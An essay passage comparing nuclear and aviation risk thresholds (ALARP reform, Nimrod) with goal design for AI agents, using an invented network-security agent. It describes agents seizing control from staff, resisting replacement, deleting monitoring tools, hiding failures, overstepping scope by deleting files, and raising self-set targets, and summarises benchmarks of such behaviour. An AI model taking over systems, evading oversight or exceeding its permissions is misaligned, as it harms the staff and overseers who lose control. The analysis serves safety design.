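Better evidence may come from the Million Person Study, an American study of people exposed to radiation slowly. The model's estimates rest mainly on about 80,000 survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who were exposed for less than a second. nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), an article on an anti-nuclear campaign site, claims that the new study directly contradicts the President's view of low doses. But it also acknowledges that nobody in the United States has yet published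 an overall numerical estimate of risk from the study, so the study cannot yet show what a safe stopping point would be.

When Gerton asked for the strongest evidence that the change would not increase risk, Nieh pointed to the unchanged limits and said that public comments would help show whether the NRC had struck the right balance. The rule was then still a proposal. The existing duty applies until a final rule replaces it, and the executive order's 18-month deadline for final rules falls in November 2026.

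### Britain's revised objectives

Britain is keeping ALARP but relaxing the levels at which inspectors stop pressing for further risk reduction. ONR (2026) published a draft of its revised Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance inspectors use to judge safety cases, on 27 July. The draft replaces the Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raises four of the dose levels.

| What the figure covers | 2014 objective | Draft focus level | Yearly risk of death at the draft level |
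|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who do not work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 1 in 40,000 |
| People off the site, normal operation | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 |
| People on the site, after a fault | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | Depends on how often the fault happens |
| People off the site, after a fault | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv | Depends on how often the fault happens |

The new name, "focus levels", is a response to Fingleton's complaint that companies treat the objectives as targets. ONR says the focus levels are not targets, and that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a company meets them. The company's legal duty still applies below the new levels, as it did below the old ones.

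ONR's reasons for the new public figure are open to the same objection as the changes in 2006. ONR considered the doses found around nuclear sites, what modern designs achieve and how accurately people can measure small doses. Measurement is a fair consideration, because nobody can enforce a level that instruments cannot detect. But none of these reasons shows that a dose of 0.1 mSv carries a trivial risk, and ONR does not explain why the risk at that dose can be five times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

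When ONR published the draft, it was waiting for the findings of the government's expert panel on tolerability, which were due in June. It intends to update its risk framework once it has them. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final principles, so the figures in the table could still change.

Ministers pressed the industry to change without waiting for the panel. After the government's response in March, the Chancellor wrote to nuclear organisations to ask how they would increase their appetite for risk within the law. Shanks (2026), in *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, promised to start issuing interim guidance immediately so that projects such as the Sizewell C power station could benefit. Telling companies to accept more risk without saying how much has the same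 fault as telling them to minimise it, because neither instruction includes a stopping point.

In the foreword to the UK government's response, the Prime Minister writes that a decision that adds cost and delay "with little meaningful benefit" should not proceed. This test would have ruled out the filters. Used carelessly, it could also reverse the burden of proof. Under *Edwards*, the company must show that a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate, but an official applying the foreword's test might expect an inspector to prove that the benefit is meaningful. For rare accidents, that proof is often unavailable until one happens.

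A separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, will oversee the reforms and assess their effects. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* describes the panel's members as senior figures from government, regulators and industry, together with members of Fingleton's taskforce. ONR's account mentions no trade union or group representing people who live near nuclear sites. The panel will be able to measure shorter approval times within a year or two, but it could take decades to find out whether the reforms have made a serious accident more likely.

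### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct in a compartment near the wing. The danger had existed for decades because designers had put sources of fuel and heat close together.

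The Ministry of Defence had a chance to find it between 2001 and 2005, when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear when it presented the work as complete. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards inadequately and treated the aircraft's risks as tolerable and ALARP.

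That conclusion had no basis for the unclassified hazards. Nobody can judge whether a further measure is worth its cost without first assessing the hazard, and the teams had not weighed cost against safety in these cases.

Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had suffered because people widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He also criticised the ministry for giving too much attention to cost targets, and QinetiQ for failing to act as a properly independent check.

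The Nimrod safety case took about four years and produced a great deal of paper, so effort is a poor measure of whether work has gone far enough. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand. Sixteen years later Fingleton, who was looking for work that had gone too far, also recommended shorter safety cases that operators could use. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. A safety case that long can include unnecessary analysis of a trivial risk and still leave the analysis of a fatal risk unfinished.

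### Probabilities that are too low

The Nimrod's assessors rated a fuel leak in the compartment where the fire probably began as "improbable", although the fleet's records showed that fuel leaks were common. A reviewer can often catch this kind of mistake with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company claims that a part fails once in 1,000 aircraft-years. If a fleet of 40 aircraft has flown for ten years, the company should expect 0.4 failures. If the maintenance records show five, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a part that reliable would fail five or more times in only about 1 in 16,000 such fleets.

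A clean record is much weaker evidence. If the same fleet has had no fatal accidents in its 400 aircraft-years, each aircraft's true risk could still be as high as 1 in 135 a year, since a fleet with that risk would have about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Thirty years can therefore pass without a disaster even when the risk is higher than any regulator would tolerate.

Small errors also multiply when an accident requires several failures. A company might estimate the chances of a leak, a spark and a failed detector at 1 in 100 each, which gives 1 in a million for all three. If each chance is really 1 in 30, the combined chance is 1 in 27,000, about 37 times higher. The error is larger if one cause, such as poor maintenance, makes all three failures more likely at once.

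### Removing a safeguard

"Reverse ALARP" is a cost argument for removing a safeguard or leaving a broken one unrepaired. In a hypothetical case, a gas detection system costs £60,000 a year to run and prevents £20,000 a year of expected harm. The company argues that doing without it would save three times the value of the harm it prevents.

This argument fails if the plant's risk is high enough for a disproportion factor of 10. A company without the system would have to install it at any cost up to £200,000 a year, so a company that already has it cannot justify removing it to save £60,000. The company compared the saving directly with the harm and left out the factor. To apply the test consistently, it would have to show that the saving was grossly disproportionate to the added risk.

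HSE is generally stricter and does not accept a less protective arrangement just because it is much cheaper. There is good reason to be suspicious of such proposals, because the company has usually already paid for the equipment and would save only the running costs. It may also be responding to budget pressure rather than to anything it has learned about the risk.

But a ban on removing safeguards would contribute to the tightening that Fingleton describes. If every safeguard is permanent, a safeguard bought by mistake adds to costs for the life of the plant and may become good practice at the next plant. Companies would also hesitate to try new measures that they could never withdraw. A regulator should allow removal if the hazard has gone, a better safeguard has replaced the old one, or new evidence shows that the benefit was always tiny, but not because of a budget cut. As an example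 of the first case, Fingleton argues that ordinary safety rules should apply to a submarine that contains no nuclear material.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can begin with the last measure the company took and the first one it refused. In the earlier example, where each measure cost £1 million, a company that stopped after four stopped too late, because the fourth cost 222 times its safety benefit of £4,500. If the company stopped after one, it refused a measure that cost 2.2 times its benefit, which was too early if the disproportion factor was 3.

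Several further checks do not require a full recalculation:

1. Count the open and unclassified hazards. Each needs an owner, a date and temporary protection, and the company should not call the risk from any of them ALARP until somebody has assessed it.
2. Trace each expensive requirement to its origin. It may come from the law or from good practice at a similar plant, but it may also come from a guess about what an inspector would want. If it is a guess, ask the inspector.
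3. Compare the claimed probabilities with records of faults and near misses, as well as accidents.
4. Multiply and divide the accident frequency by ten. If the decision changes, the company needs an engineering argument as well as a calculation.
5. When a standard or safeguard has changed, find out what prompted it. New evidence about the danger is a good reason, and so is a change in the price of protection. A tighter budget or a competitor's better figures are weak reasons.
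6. Find out who chose the estimates, who would have paid if they had been less favourable, and whether the independent adviser could disagree without losing the contract.

The reviewer should also look at how earlier disagreements ended. If a company has never successfully challenged an inspector, it may be accepting unnecessary work. If inspectors have never rejected one of its claims that a risk is ALARP, they may not be checking those claims. If both are true, the reviewer should pick a few hazards and, with someone who operates the plant, work through them from the beginning.

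## Writing a risk threshold into an AI agent's goal

A company that takes safety work too far mostly wastes money. An AI agent with a badly written safety goal could do more damage, because it might take control away from people to stop them from causing harm.

Suppose a company tells an agent to protect its computer network for a year. If the agent does nothing, there is a 5 per cent chance of a breach, which would cost £20 million (all figures in this example are invented). The agent has three other options. Under option A, it installs security updates promptly and monitors the network. Under option B, it also locks employees out of their accounts at the first sign of anything unusual. Under option C, it takes control of every system away from the staff.

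| Option | Yearly risk of a breach | Expected loss | Cost | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | £1,000,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| A | 0.8% | £160,000 | £50,000 | £210,000 |
| B | 0.5% | £100,000 | £400,000 | £500,000 |
| C | 0.05% | £10,000 | £150,000 | £160,000 |

The costs include only what the company would pay for, so they leave out what the staff would lose under C, when they could no longer run their own systems.

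### Six rules and the options they select

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise risk | Take the option with the lowest risk | C |
| Satisfice | Accept any option with a risk of 1% or less | A, B or C |
| Maximise confidence | Take the option most likely to have a true risk below 1% | C |
| Cap the score for the year | Score 1 for a year without a breach and never more than 1, then maximise the expected score | C |
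| Test cost in money | Take the option with the lowest cost plus expected loss | C |
| Stop at a lower line | Go through the options from the cheapest upwards and take the first with a risk of 1% or less | A |

Four of the six rules select the takeover, and satisficing permits it.

Maximising confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent is a less modest goal than it looks, because the risks in the table are estimates. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that A's true risk is below 1 per cent, 90 per cent sure for B and 99.9 per cent sure for C. If its goal is to be as sure as possible, it takes C, for the same reason that Soares's broom keeps adding water to a full cauldron. Requiring a set level of confidence, such as 75 per cent, would avoid this, but all three options would then pass and the agent would be a satisficer again.

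Capping the score can produce either a satisficer or a minimiser, depending on where the designer puts the cap. Suppose the agent scores 1 for a year without a breach and 0 for a year with one. Its expected score is then 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk, which is 0.992 for A and 0.9995 for C. A cap of 0.99 on the expected score makes A, B and C equally good. A cap of 1 on the year's actual score changes nothing, because no year can score more than 1, so the agent takes C.

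The cost test favours C because it costs £100,000 more than A but reduces the expected loss by £150,000. A becomes the better option only if someone prices the staff's loss of control at more than £50,000 a year. A British-style bias towards safety raises that figure, to £350,000 with a disproportion factor of 3. The right price also depends on the stakes. If a breach would cost £200 million, C would reduce the expected loss by £1.5 million compared with A, and a price of £350,000 would not prevent the takeover even without the disproportion factor. A company that never wants an agent to take over its systems should forbid C outright.

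An agent that stops at a lower line reaches A first, finds that 0.8 per cent is low enough, and never considers C. It stops searching at HSE's broadly acceptable level, without the legal duty that British companies still have below it. As a result, the agent will miss some cheap reductions in risk. If another measure cut the risk to 0.1 per cent for £1 more than A, the agent would not buy it.

The rule also depends on A being available. Without A, C is the cheapest option that meets the threshold, at £150,000, so the agent would take over the network even though B meets the threshold too. The agent therefore has to rank its options by how much they disrupt other people as well as by price.

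### What a satisficer leaves open

Armstrong (2015) argues in *Defining a proper satisficer* that the usual idea of a satisficer is underdefined. People imagine an agent that reaches its goal with the least effort and disturbs the world no more than it has to, but a threshold requires neither. Many pathological behaviours also reach the threshold, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid them.

A maximiser seldom has two equally good options, but a satisficer will usually have many acceptable ones, and something outside its goal then decides between them. One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that if an agent can meet its goal either by making ten paperclips or by making ten paperclips and killing everyone, it could take whichever plan its search produces first.

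Another commenter proposed a "well-behaved" satisficer, which would try options in ascending order of effort and harm to others. To correct the light in a room, it would adjust the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. Formally, the agent finds the option *x* that minimises *n*(*x*), subject to *u*(*x*) > *u*₀, where *n* measures effort and side effects, *u* measures how well the option achieves the goal, and *u*₀ is the threshold. If *n* includes the staff's loss of control, the network agent considers A before B and B before C, and it no longer chooses C when A is unavailable.

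This is the most useful repair in the exchange, but it moves much of the difficulty into *n*. The agent has no reason to avoid any harm that the designer leaves out of *n*. An agent that finds the exact minimum of *n* is also still an optimiser, although a less dangerous one, and will use all the risk the threshold allows. It would choose a plan with a 0.99 per cent risk over A if that plan disrupted the staff very slightly less. The commenter suggested that the order need only be roughly ascending, to keep the search simple. This would also make the agent less likely to exploit tiny differences.

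Armstrong also wanted to automate the choice of threshold, because people usually set one after seeing how hard a problem is. His ideal agent would fall short of its goal rather than cause major disruption. That suits an agent making paperclips, but a safety threshold that loosens when the work is difficult has the same weakness as Simon's aspiration level, so a person should decide whether to accept more risk.

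### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

Armstrong had earlier made the stronger claim that an easy way for a satisficer to reach its goal, if it can rewrite itself, is to become a maximiser. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), he imagines an agent that needs an expected nine paperclips and stops once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It doesn't go on to make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

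His argument compares two agents with the same measure of success, *U*:

expected *U* if a maximiser exists ≥ expected *U* if a satisficer exists

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected *U*, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. Replacing a satisficer with a maximiser therefore cannot lower expected *U*, unless others punish the agent for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a complicated plan that would reach its threshold can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new version. Armstrong concludes that this is easier for the satisficer when rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out the plan.

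The network agent could do something similar without changing its own code, by writing a short program with the goal of preventing breaches and giving it full access to the network. That program would choose C, and the risk would fall to 0.05 per cent, well below the threshold.

Several commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that an agent always satisfied with its present state would never do anything. But his inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan. For the agent to "want" to become one, as his title says, it would need something more, such as a preference for easy plans or a threshold it cannot reach without changing.

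One commenter gave an example of a threshold that a satisficer can reach only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns the nine down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn it down and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

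The example works because Sally judges each choice separately. If she could commit before the toss to refusing the first prize, she would reach nine without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this as further support, since an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance would already behave like a maximiser. That holds for Sally, whose threshold equals the best result she can get, but not for the network agent, which can reach 1 per cent with A, well within its threshold.

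Other commenters wanted to build the threshold into the agent's measure of success, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing. Armstrong replied that such an agent is simply a maximiser with a capped score, and he and the commenter who pressed the point agreed that they were now arguing about words. But the difference affects which gambles an agent takes. A commenter noted that an agent with a threshold on expected paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that values each outcome at no more than nine paperclips would refuse. Capping outcomes prevents such gambles, but it does not restrain an agent whose goal is to prevent a single event.

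Two objections are more practical. The first is that a satisficer might avoid seizing power because people would resist and a modest request would be more likely to succeed. This restrains the network agent as long as the staff can switch it off, but less so if the agent expects to win. Another commenter thought the more likely danger was a helper that keeps working after the satisficer has finished. The network agent could meet its threshold and stop while the program it wrote continued to lock people out.

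A second threshold would help against both the takeover and the helper. The company could require a breach risk of at most 1 per cent and staff control of at least 95 per cent of systems, which would rule out C. Armstrong showed that an agent with two thresholds is formally the same as an agent with one, because it can track whichever goal has the smaller margin. A commenter replied that each extra goal still makes it harder to find a plan that neglects what people care about. The commenter's point holds for the network, where one extra requirement removes the worst option.

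### Checking without end

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about goals with a fixed target, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping. A reasonable agent, he argues, never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. It may have miscounted, so "counting and recounting the paperclips" has a higher expected value than halting, and the agent could go on to build ever more equipment for checking. Bostrom allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation or if its goal penalises plans with very wide effects.

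The argument applies to an agent that maximises the probability of having reached its target, but not to Armstrong's satisficer, which stops once that probability is high enough, or to an agent that counts the cost of checking. Suppose the network agent estimates a 1 per cent chance that an intruder is already inside. Each audit costs £1,000 and halves that chance, and removing the intruder would save £20 million. The first audit saves an expected £100,000, the seventh about £1,560 and the eighth about £780, so the agent stops after seven.

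*Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists other ways to make large investments in equipment less attractive, including short time horizons and goals that need few resources to achieve. A deadline helps if the goal concerns an event within a fixed period. Once the period ends, nothing the agent does can change whether a breach happened during it, so further checking can't improve the score. The agent could still take extreme measures before the deadline. The goal must also concern the breach itself, because an agent rewarded for certainty would have a reason to keep checking long afterwards.

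A commenter on the guide suggested a simpler answer, which was to tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI that understood the first half of this instruction should understand the second. The guide's reply to such arguments is that an AI might know what people meant and still pursue the goal its programmers wrote. The commenter's answer has since become more plausible because people now give many agents their goals in ordinary English. But such an agent might not keep following the second half of the instruction throughout a long task.

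### When no option meets the threshold

Suppose attackers discover a new flaw, and the risk rises to 4 per cent under A, 2.5 per cent under B and 1.2 per cent under C. No option now meets the 1 per cent threshold. If the agent has instructions to keep searching until it finds one that does, its goal is open-ended again. It might take over the network and then look for further measures, such as breaking into the attackers' computers. One of Armstrong's commenters noted that a satisficer that has not met its threshold can make the same decisions as a maximiser. Another predicted that if an opponent made the threshold hard to reach, a satisficer "would use everything it has" to stop the opponent.

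Armstrong wanted to rule out that behaviour by designing a satisficer that would not effectively resist an agent trying to defeat its goal. This would be a poor design for network security, because resisting attackers is the agent's job. The company should restrict the agent's methods but let it use the permitted ones as well as it can.

A safety regulator would normally close an activity whose risk is above the limit of tolerability. The agent's instruction has to include an equivalent response for when no approved measure meets the threshold. For example, the agent could apply the safest approved measure, tell a named manager and stop looking for other measures. The manager could then disconnect the customer database, or accept a higher risk for a week while engineers fix the flaw. Some networks, such as a hospital's, may be too dangerous to switch off, which is another reason to leave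 the decision to a person. The agent must also lose nothing by reporting failure, or it will have an incentive to hide the failure.

Some evidence suggests that pressure to reach a target leads agents to break other rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes tests of 12 large language models, the text-trained programs on which most current agents run. Some versions of each task ordered the agent to achieve a result, and others only created pressure through a performance target. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates ranging from zero to 62.8 per cent, and most had rates of 25 per cent or more. In many cases a model later judged its own conduct unethical. The experiment did not isolate the effect of impossible targets, but the model with a rate of zero shows that the pressure did not make violations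 unavoidable.

### Staying below the line for ever

If the company wants the chance of a breach ever happening to be less than 1 per cent, A fails in its second year, when the combined risk reaches about 1.6 per cent. After ten years it is 7.7 per cent. Even C would exceed 1 per cent after 21 years. Any constant yearly risk, however low, would eventually add up to more than the limit, so the agent would have to keep reducing the risk every year.

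Making an agent responsible for keeping the risk within 1 per cent in every future year would give it unbounded reasons to acquire power, even though its goal for any one year is bounded. The agent could improve its chances of meeting the limit in 2040 by building up reserves now and by making sure that nobody replaces it with an agent that might do the job badly.

A permanent duty can also fail if the agent shuts out new information. When a commenter suggested that a satisficer should care about continuing to meet its threshold, Armstrong answered that an agent that must never let its expected success fall below the threshold can reach it once and then blind itself or switch itself off. Its estimate can then never fall, because no new information will arrive. A network agent could do the same by deleting its monitoring tools as soon as it calculates a risk of 0.8 per cent.

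The company can avoid the long-term incentive by giving the agent a one-year mandate, after which people decide whether to renew it and on what terms. The limit should apply to the actual risk of a breach during that year, not the agent's estimate of it. But the agent could meet this year's limit by postponing repairs until next January, so someone has to inspect the network at the end of the year and count any damage the agent leaves behind.

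### Letting the agent estimate its own risk

In the illustration, the agent knows every risk and cost. A real agent would have to estimate them, like a company that writes its own safety case without an independent adviser. It could bring its estimate of the risk below the threshold by assuming attackers are unskilled, or by not reading logs that would raise the estimate. It could keep C attractive by assuming the staff do not mind losing control.

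Unintentional errors in risk estimates also make a threshold less reliable, because the agent selects among its own estimates. Suppose it considers 100 cheap plans, each with a true risk of 2 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly estimated as below a 1 per cent threshold. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of these plans appears to pass. An agent that accepts the cheapest plan below the threshold will probably choose one of them. Examining more plans makes the problem worse, so a more capable search reduces the threshold's reliability unless the estimates also improve.

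The company can reduce this danger by keeping a short list of approved measures and having someone else estimate their risks. But a second AI that checks the first can bring back the endless work that the threshold was supposed to prevent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "over-rejection", a common failure in which a checking agent turns down results that already meet the overall goal. The paper attributes this to the checker giving too much weight to its own task of admitting only answers that are beyond doubt. The checker therefore needs its own stopping rule. For instance, it might have to name a specific fault each time it rejects a plan, and pass the case to a person after two rejections.

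### Tests of whether language-model agents stop

Many arguments about satisficers concern an agent that calculates expected values exactly. Language models may not work that way, so experiments are a better guide to whether they stop at a target.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple simulations of 100 steps. In one simulation, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target despite random changes. At each step it chose how much to add. It earned one point for each unit it added, but when the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Another simulation had two independent quantities, each with its own target. The researchers ran each simulation ten times for each model, and showed the model its full history of actions and scores.

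Both models mostly succeeded with one target, but with two, both sometimes pushed one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb until it finished 227 units too high. In another, its additions grew until it was adding 325 units in a single step, with the quantity almost 11,000 units above its target. At that point, it was earning 325 points per step and losing about 110,000.

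The models earned points for every unit they added, so they had a reason to stay near the top of the permitted range. They had no reason to go thousands of units past it, so they were not exploiting a loophole. A model that had overshot could only add nothing and wait for the random changes to bring the quantity down. Both models did this in the task with one target, but often failed to in the task with two.

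Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions or fall back on maximising when it is uncertain. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they present it as evidence about behaviour, not the mechanism. They also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", so the experiment is a poor test of an agent told to stop when it has done enough. They looked for patterns by hand and gave no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

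Even so, the result matters for the network agent, because the suggested protection against a takeover was a second threshold, and these models could hold one target but not reliably two. In another simulation, they had to divide their effort between two goals with diminishing returns, and both models tended to put all their effort into one. Telling them that balance was beneficial improved their performance but did not stop the failures. A company that relies on two thresholds should test the agent on runs as long as its real work, since a test of 20 steps would have missed the failure that began after 40.

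A model that sets its own target may also raise it later. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play an investment game in which every gamble lost money on average and the player could leave at any time. When the prompt asked the model to set its own profit goal, models raised their target during play in about 48 to 50 per cent of games, compared with 11 to 17 per cent without that request. The bankruptcy rate rose from about 19 to 36 per cent. When the researchers counted only targets that the model stated outright, models raised them in 25 to 37 per cent of games with the request and almost none without it.

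An instruction to maximise the reward did not increase bankruptcies in the investment game. In a related slot-machine game, an instruction to maximise *expected* value reduced the extra bankruptcies from letting models choose their own stakes. This makes sense because every bet loses money on average, so a model that truly maximised expected value would leave at once.

Another slot-machine test suggests that the freedom to revise a decision is part of the problem. One small model went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose its stake once, and in 85 per cent when it could change it every round. With the stake fixed, it usually stopped at its first loss. Gambling differs greatly from network security, and most of the six models were small. Still, the results are a reason for the company to set the risk threshold itself and prevent the agent from changing it during the year.

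Agents may also finish a task and do something else that nobody asked for. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. In one task, the agent had to tidy a folder and was supposed to delete two junk files. Three of the four agent products also deleted the only copy of a set of passwords, although they could have completed the task without touching it.

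Much depended on whether the user had spelled out what the agent could do. When the researchers removed only the passage describing the permitted scope, the share of runs with unauthorised actions rose from zero to 17.1 per cent for Claude Code, one of the products tested. Qu and colleagues warn people who design tests that an agent that follows a written list may not be working out the boundaries for itself. The result also gives companies a reason to write such a list, although no list will cover everything.

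These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Qu and colleagues included only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised behaviour in 19.51 per cent of 10,000 harmless runs, but its method gives more runs to the scenarios that most often cause it. Neither experiment set a level of risk at which an agent should stop. They measured the side effects that a threshold doesn't rule out, which is why C is acceptable to a satisficer.

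The software around the model made a larger difference than the model itself. Qu and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs with OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent with three products that are more permissive. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product. The company in the illustration could similarly require a manager's approval before the agent removes anyone's access. The agent might still calculate that C is the best option, but it couldn't carry out that option alone.

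## Limiting how hard an AI agent pursues a safety goal

A rule that requires a manager's approval protects the network only from actions that someone thought to list. Other designs change how the agent chooses, so that it is less likely to select an extreme option. In the network illustration, the yearly breach risk is 5 per cent if the agent does nothing, 0.8 per cent under A (updates and monitoring), 0.5 per cent under B (lockouts) and 0.05 per cent under C (the takeover).

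### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that stays fairly close to what trusted people would do. It starts with the probability that trusted people would take each action, then picks at random from the best fraction *q* of that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, calls this a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

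Suppose experienced administrators would choose A 70 per cent of the time, nothing 15 per cent, B 14.9 per cent and C 0.1 per cent. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes its choice in three steps:

1. It ranks the options by breach risk, which puts C first, then B, A and doing nothing.
2. It works down the ranking until it has collected 10 per cent of the administrators' probability. C supplies 0.1 points of this and B supplies the other 9.9.
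3. It picks at random from that tenth, so it chooses B 99 per cent of the time and C 1 per cent.

A maximiser would choose C every time. The quantilizer chooses it ten times as often as the administrators do, and no option can gain more than that, because the third step multiplies a probability by at most 1/*q*. The same limit applies to any harm that the agent's score leaves out:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

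If C does £5 million of damage that the score leaves out, and the other options do none, the expected hidden damage per decision is £5,000 for the administrators, £50,000 for the quantilizer and £5 million for the maximiser. The designer only has to know that trusted people rarely choose C, not what is wrong with it. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

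The choice of *q* determines how much restraint remains.

| *q* | Do nothing | A | B | C | Average breach risk | Chance of at least one C in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 70% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 1.38% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 82.4% | 17.5% | 0.12% | 0.75% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 29.8% | 0.2% | 0.71% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.50% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.05% | 100% |

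An agent that copies the administrators exactly (*q* = 1) doesn't meet the company's 1 per cent threshold, because the administrators sometimes do nothing. Dropping the worst 15 per cent of their choices (*q* = 0.85) meets it and hardly changes the chance of a takeover. Lowering *q* to 0.1 reduces the breach risk by another quarter of a percentage point but makes a takeover more than eight times as likely. The company should therefore use the largest *q* that meets its threshold.

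The agent's choice also depends on how it ranks the options. At *q* = 0.1, ranking by breach risk alone leads it to B, which costs £400,000. If it ranked them by cost plus expected loss, it would choose A 99 per cent of the time, but still choose C 1 per cent of the time.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The table's last column assumes 100 independent decisions, for instance on 100 separate networks. If each has a 1 per cent chance of C, the chance of at least one C is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The risk can grow more when decisions are linked. Suppose a takeover needs three unusual steps in a row, each of which the administrators take once in 1,000 times. They would complete the takeover once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses the whole sequence at once could make this at most ten times as likely, but one that chooses each step separately could make it 1,000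 times as likely, or once in a million attempts.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the paper assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which is not true of the three-step takeover.

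The guarantee also depends on how accurate the trusted distribution is. If the agent learns the distribution from records and wrongly estimates that administrators choose C 1 per cent of the time, it will choose C 10 per cent of the time.

Hidden benefits can also mask hidden harms, a less obvious weakness that Carey (2019) identifies in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose A brings £10,000 of staff goodwill that the score leaves out. The hidden effects of the administrators' choices now average a £2,000 benefit, because frequent goodwill outweighs the rare £5 million disaster. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never picks A, so it loses the goodwill and is ten times as likely as the administrators to cause the disaster. In Carey's version of the theorem, the guarantee weakens by (1 − *q*)/*q* times the largest possible hidden benefit, or nine times that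 benefit at *q* = 0.1, and there is no guarantee if hidden benefits have no limit.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations where the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. The maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than the maximisers in all three, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only simulation where the guarantee applied.

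A quantilizer might also hand its work to a maximiser, as a satisficer could. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. But network administrators often write automated tools, and some of those tools optimise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The company would need a separate rule about what the agent may build.

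### Choosing the best of several samples

Developers already use best-of-*N* sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. A model proposes *N* candidate actions, a checker scores them, and the system uses the one with the highest score. The system can choose an action only if the model proposes it, so no action becomes more than *N* times as likely as it is in a single sample. With ten samples from the administrators' distribution, the network agent would choose C 1 per cent of the time, B 79 per cent and A 20 per cent.

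In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 60 simulated tasks for a robot arm, comparing a perfect checker with checkers that contained deliberate errors. With the perfect checker, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 per cent. With the flawed checkers, the share fell only to 9.1 per cent. In one group of tasks near people, violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent as the number of candidates went from 30 to 75, though the researchers chose that group because it showed the effect strongly.

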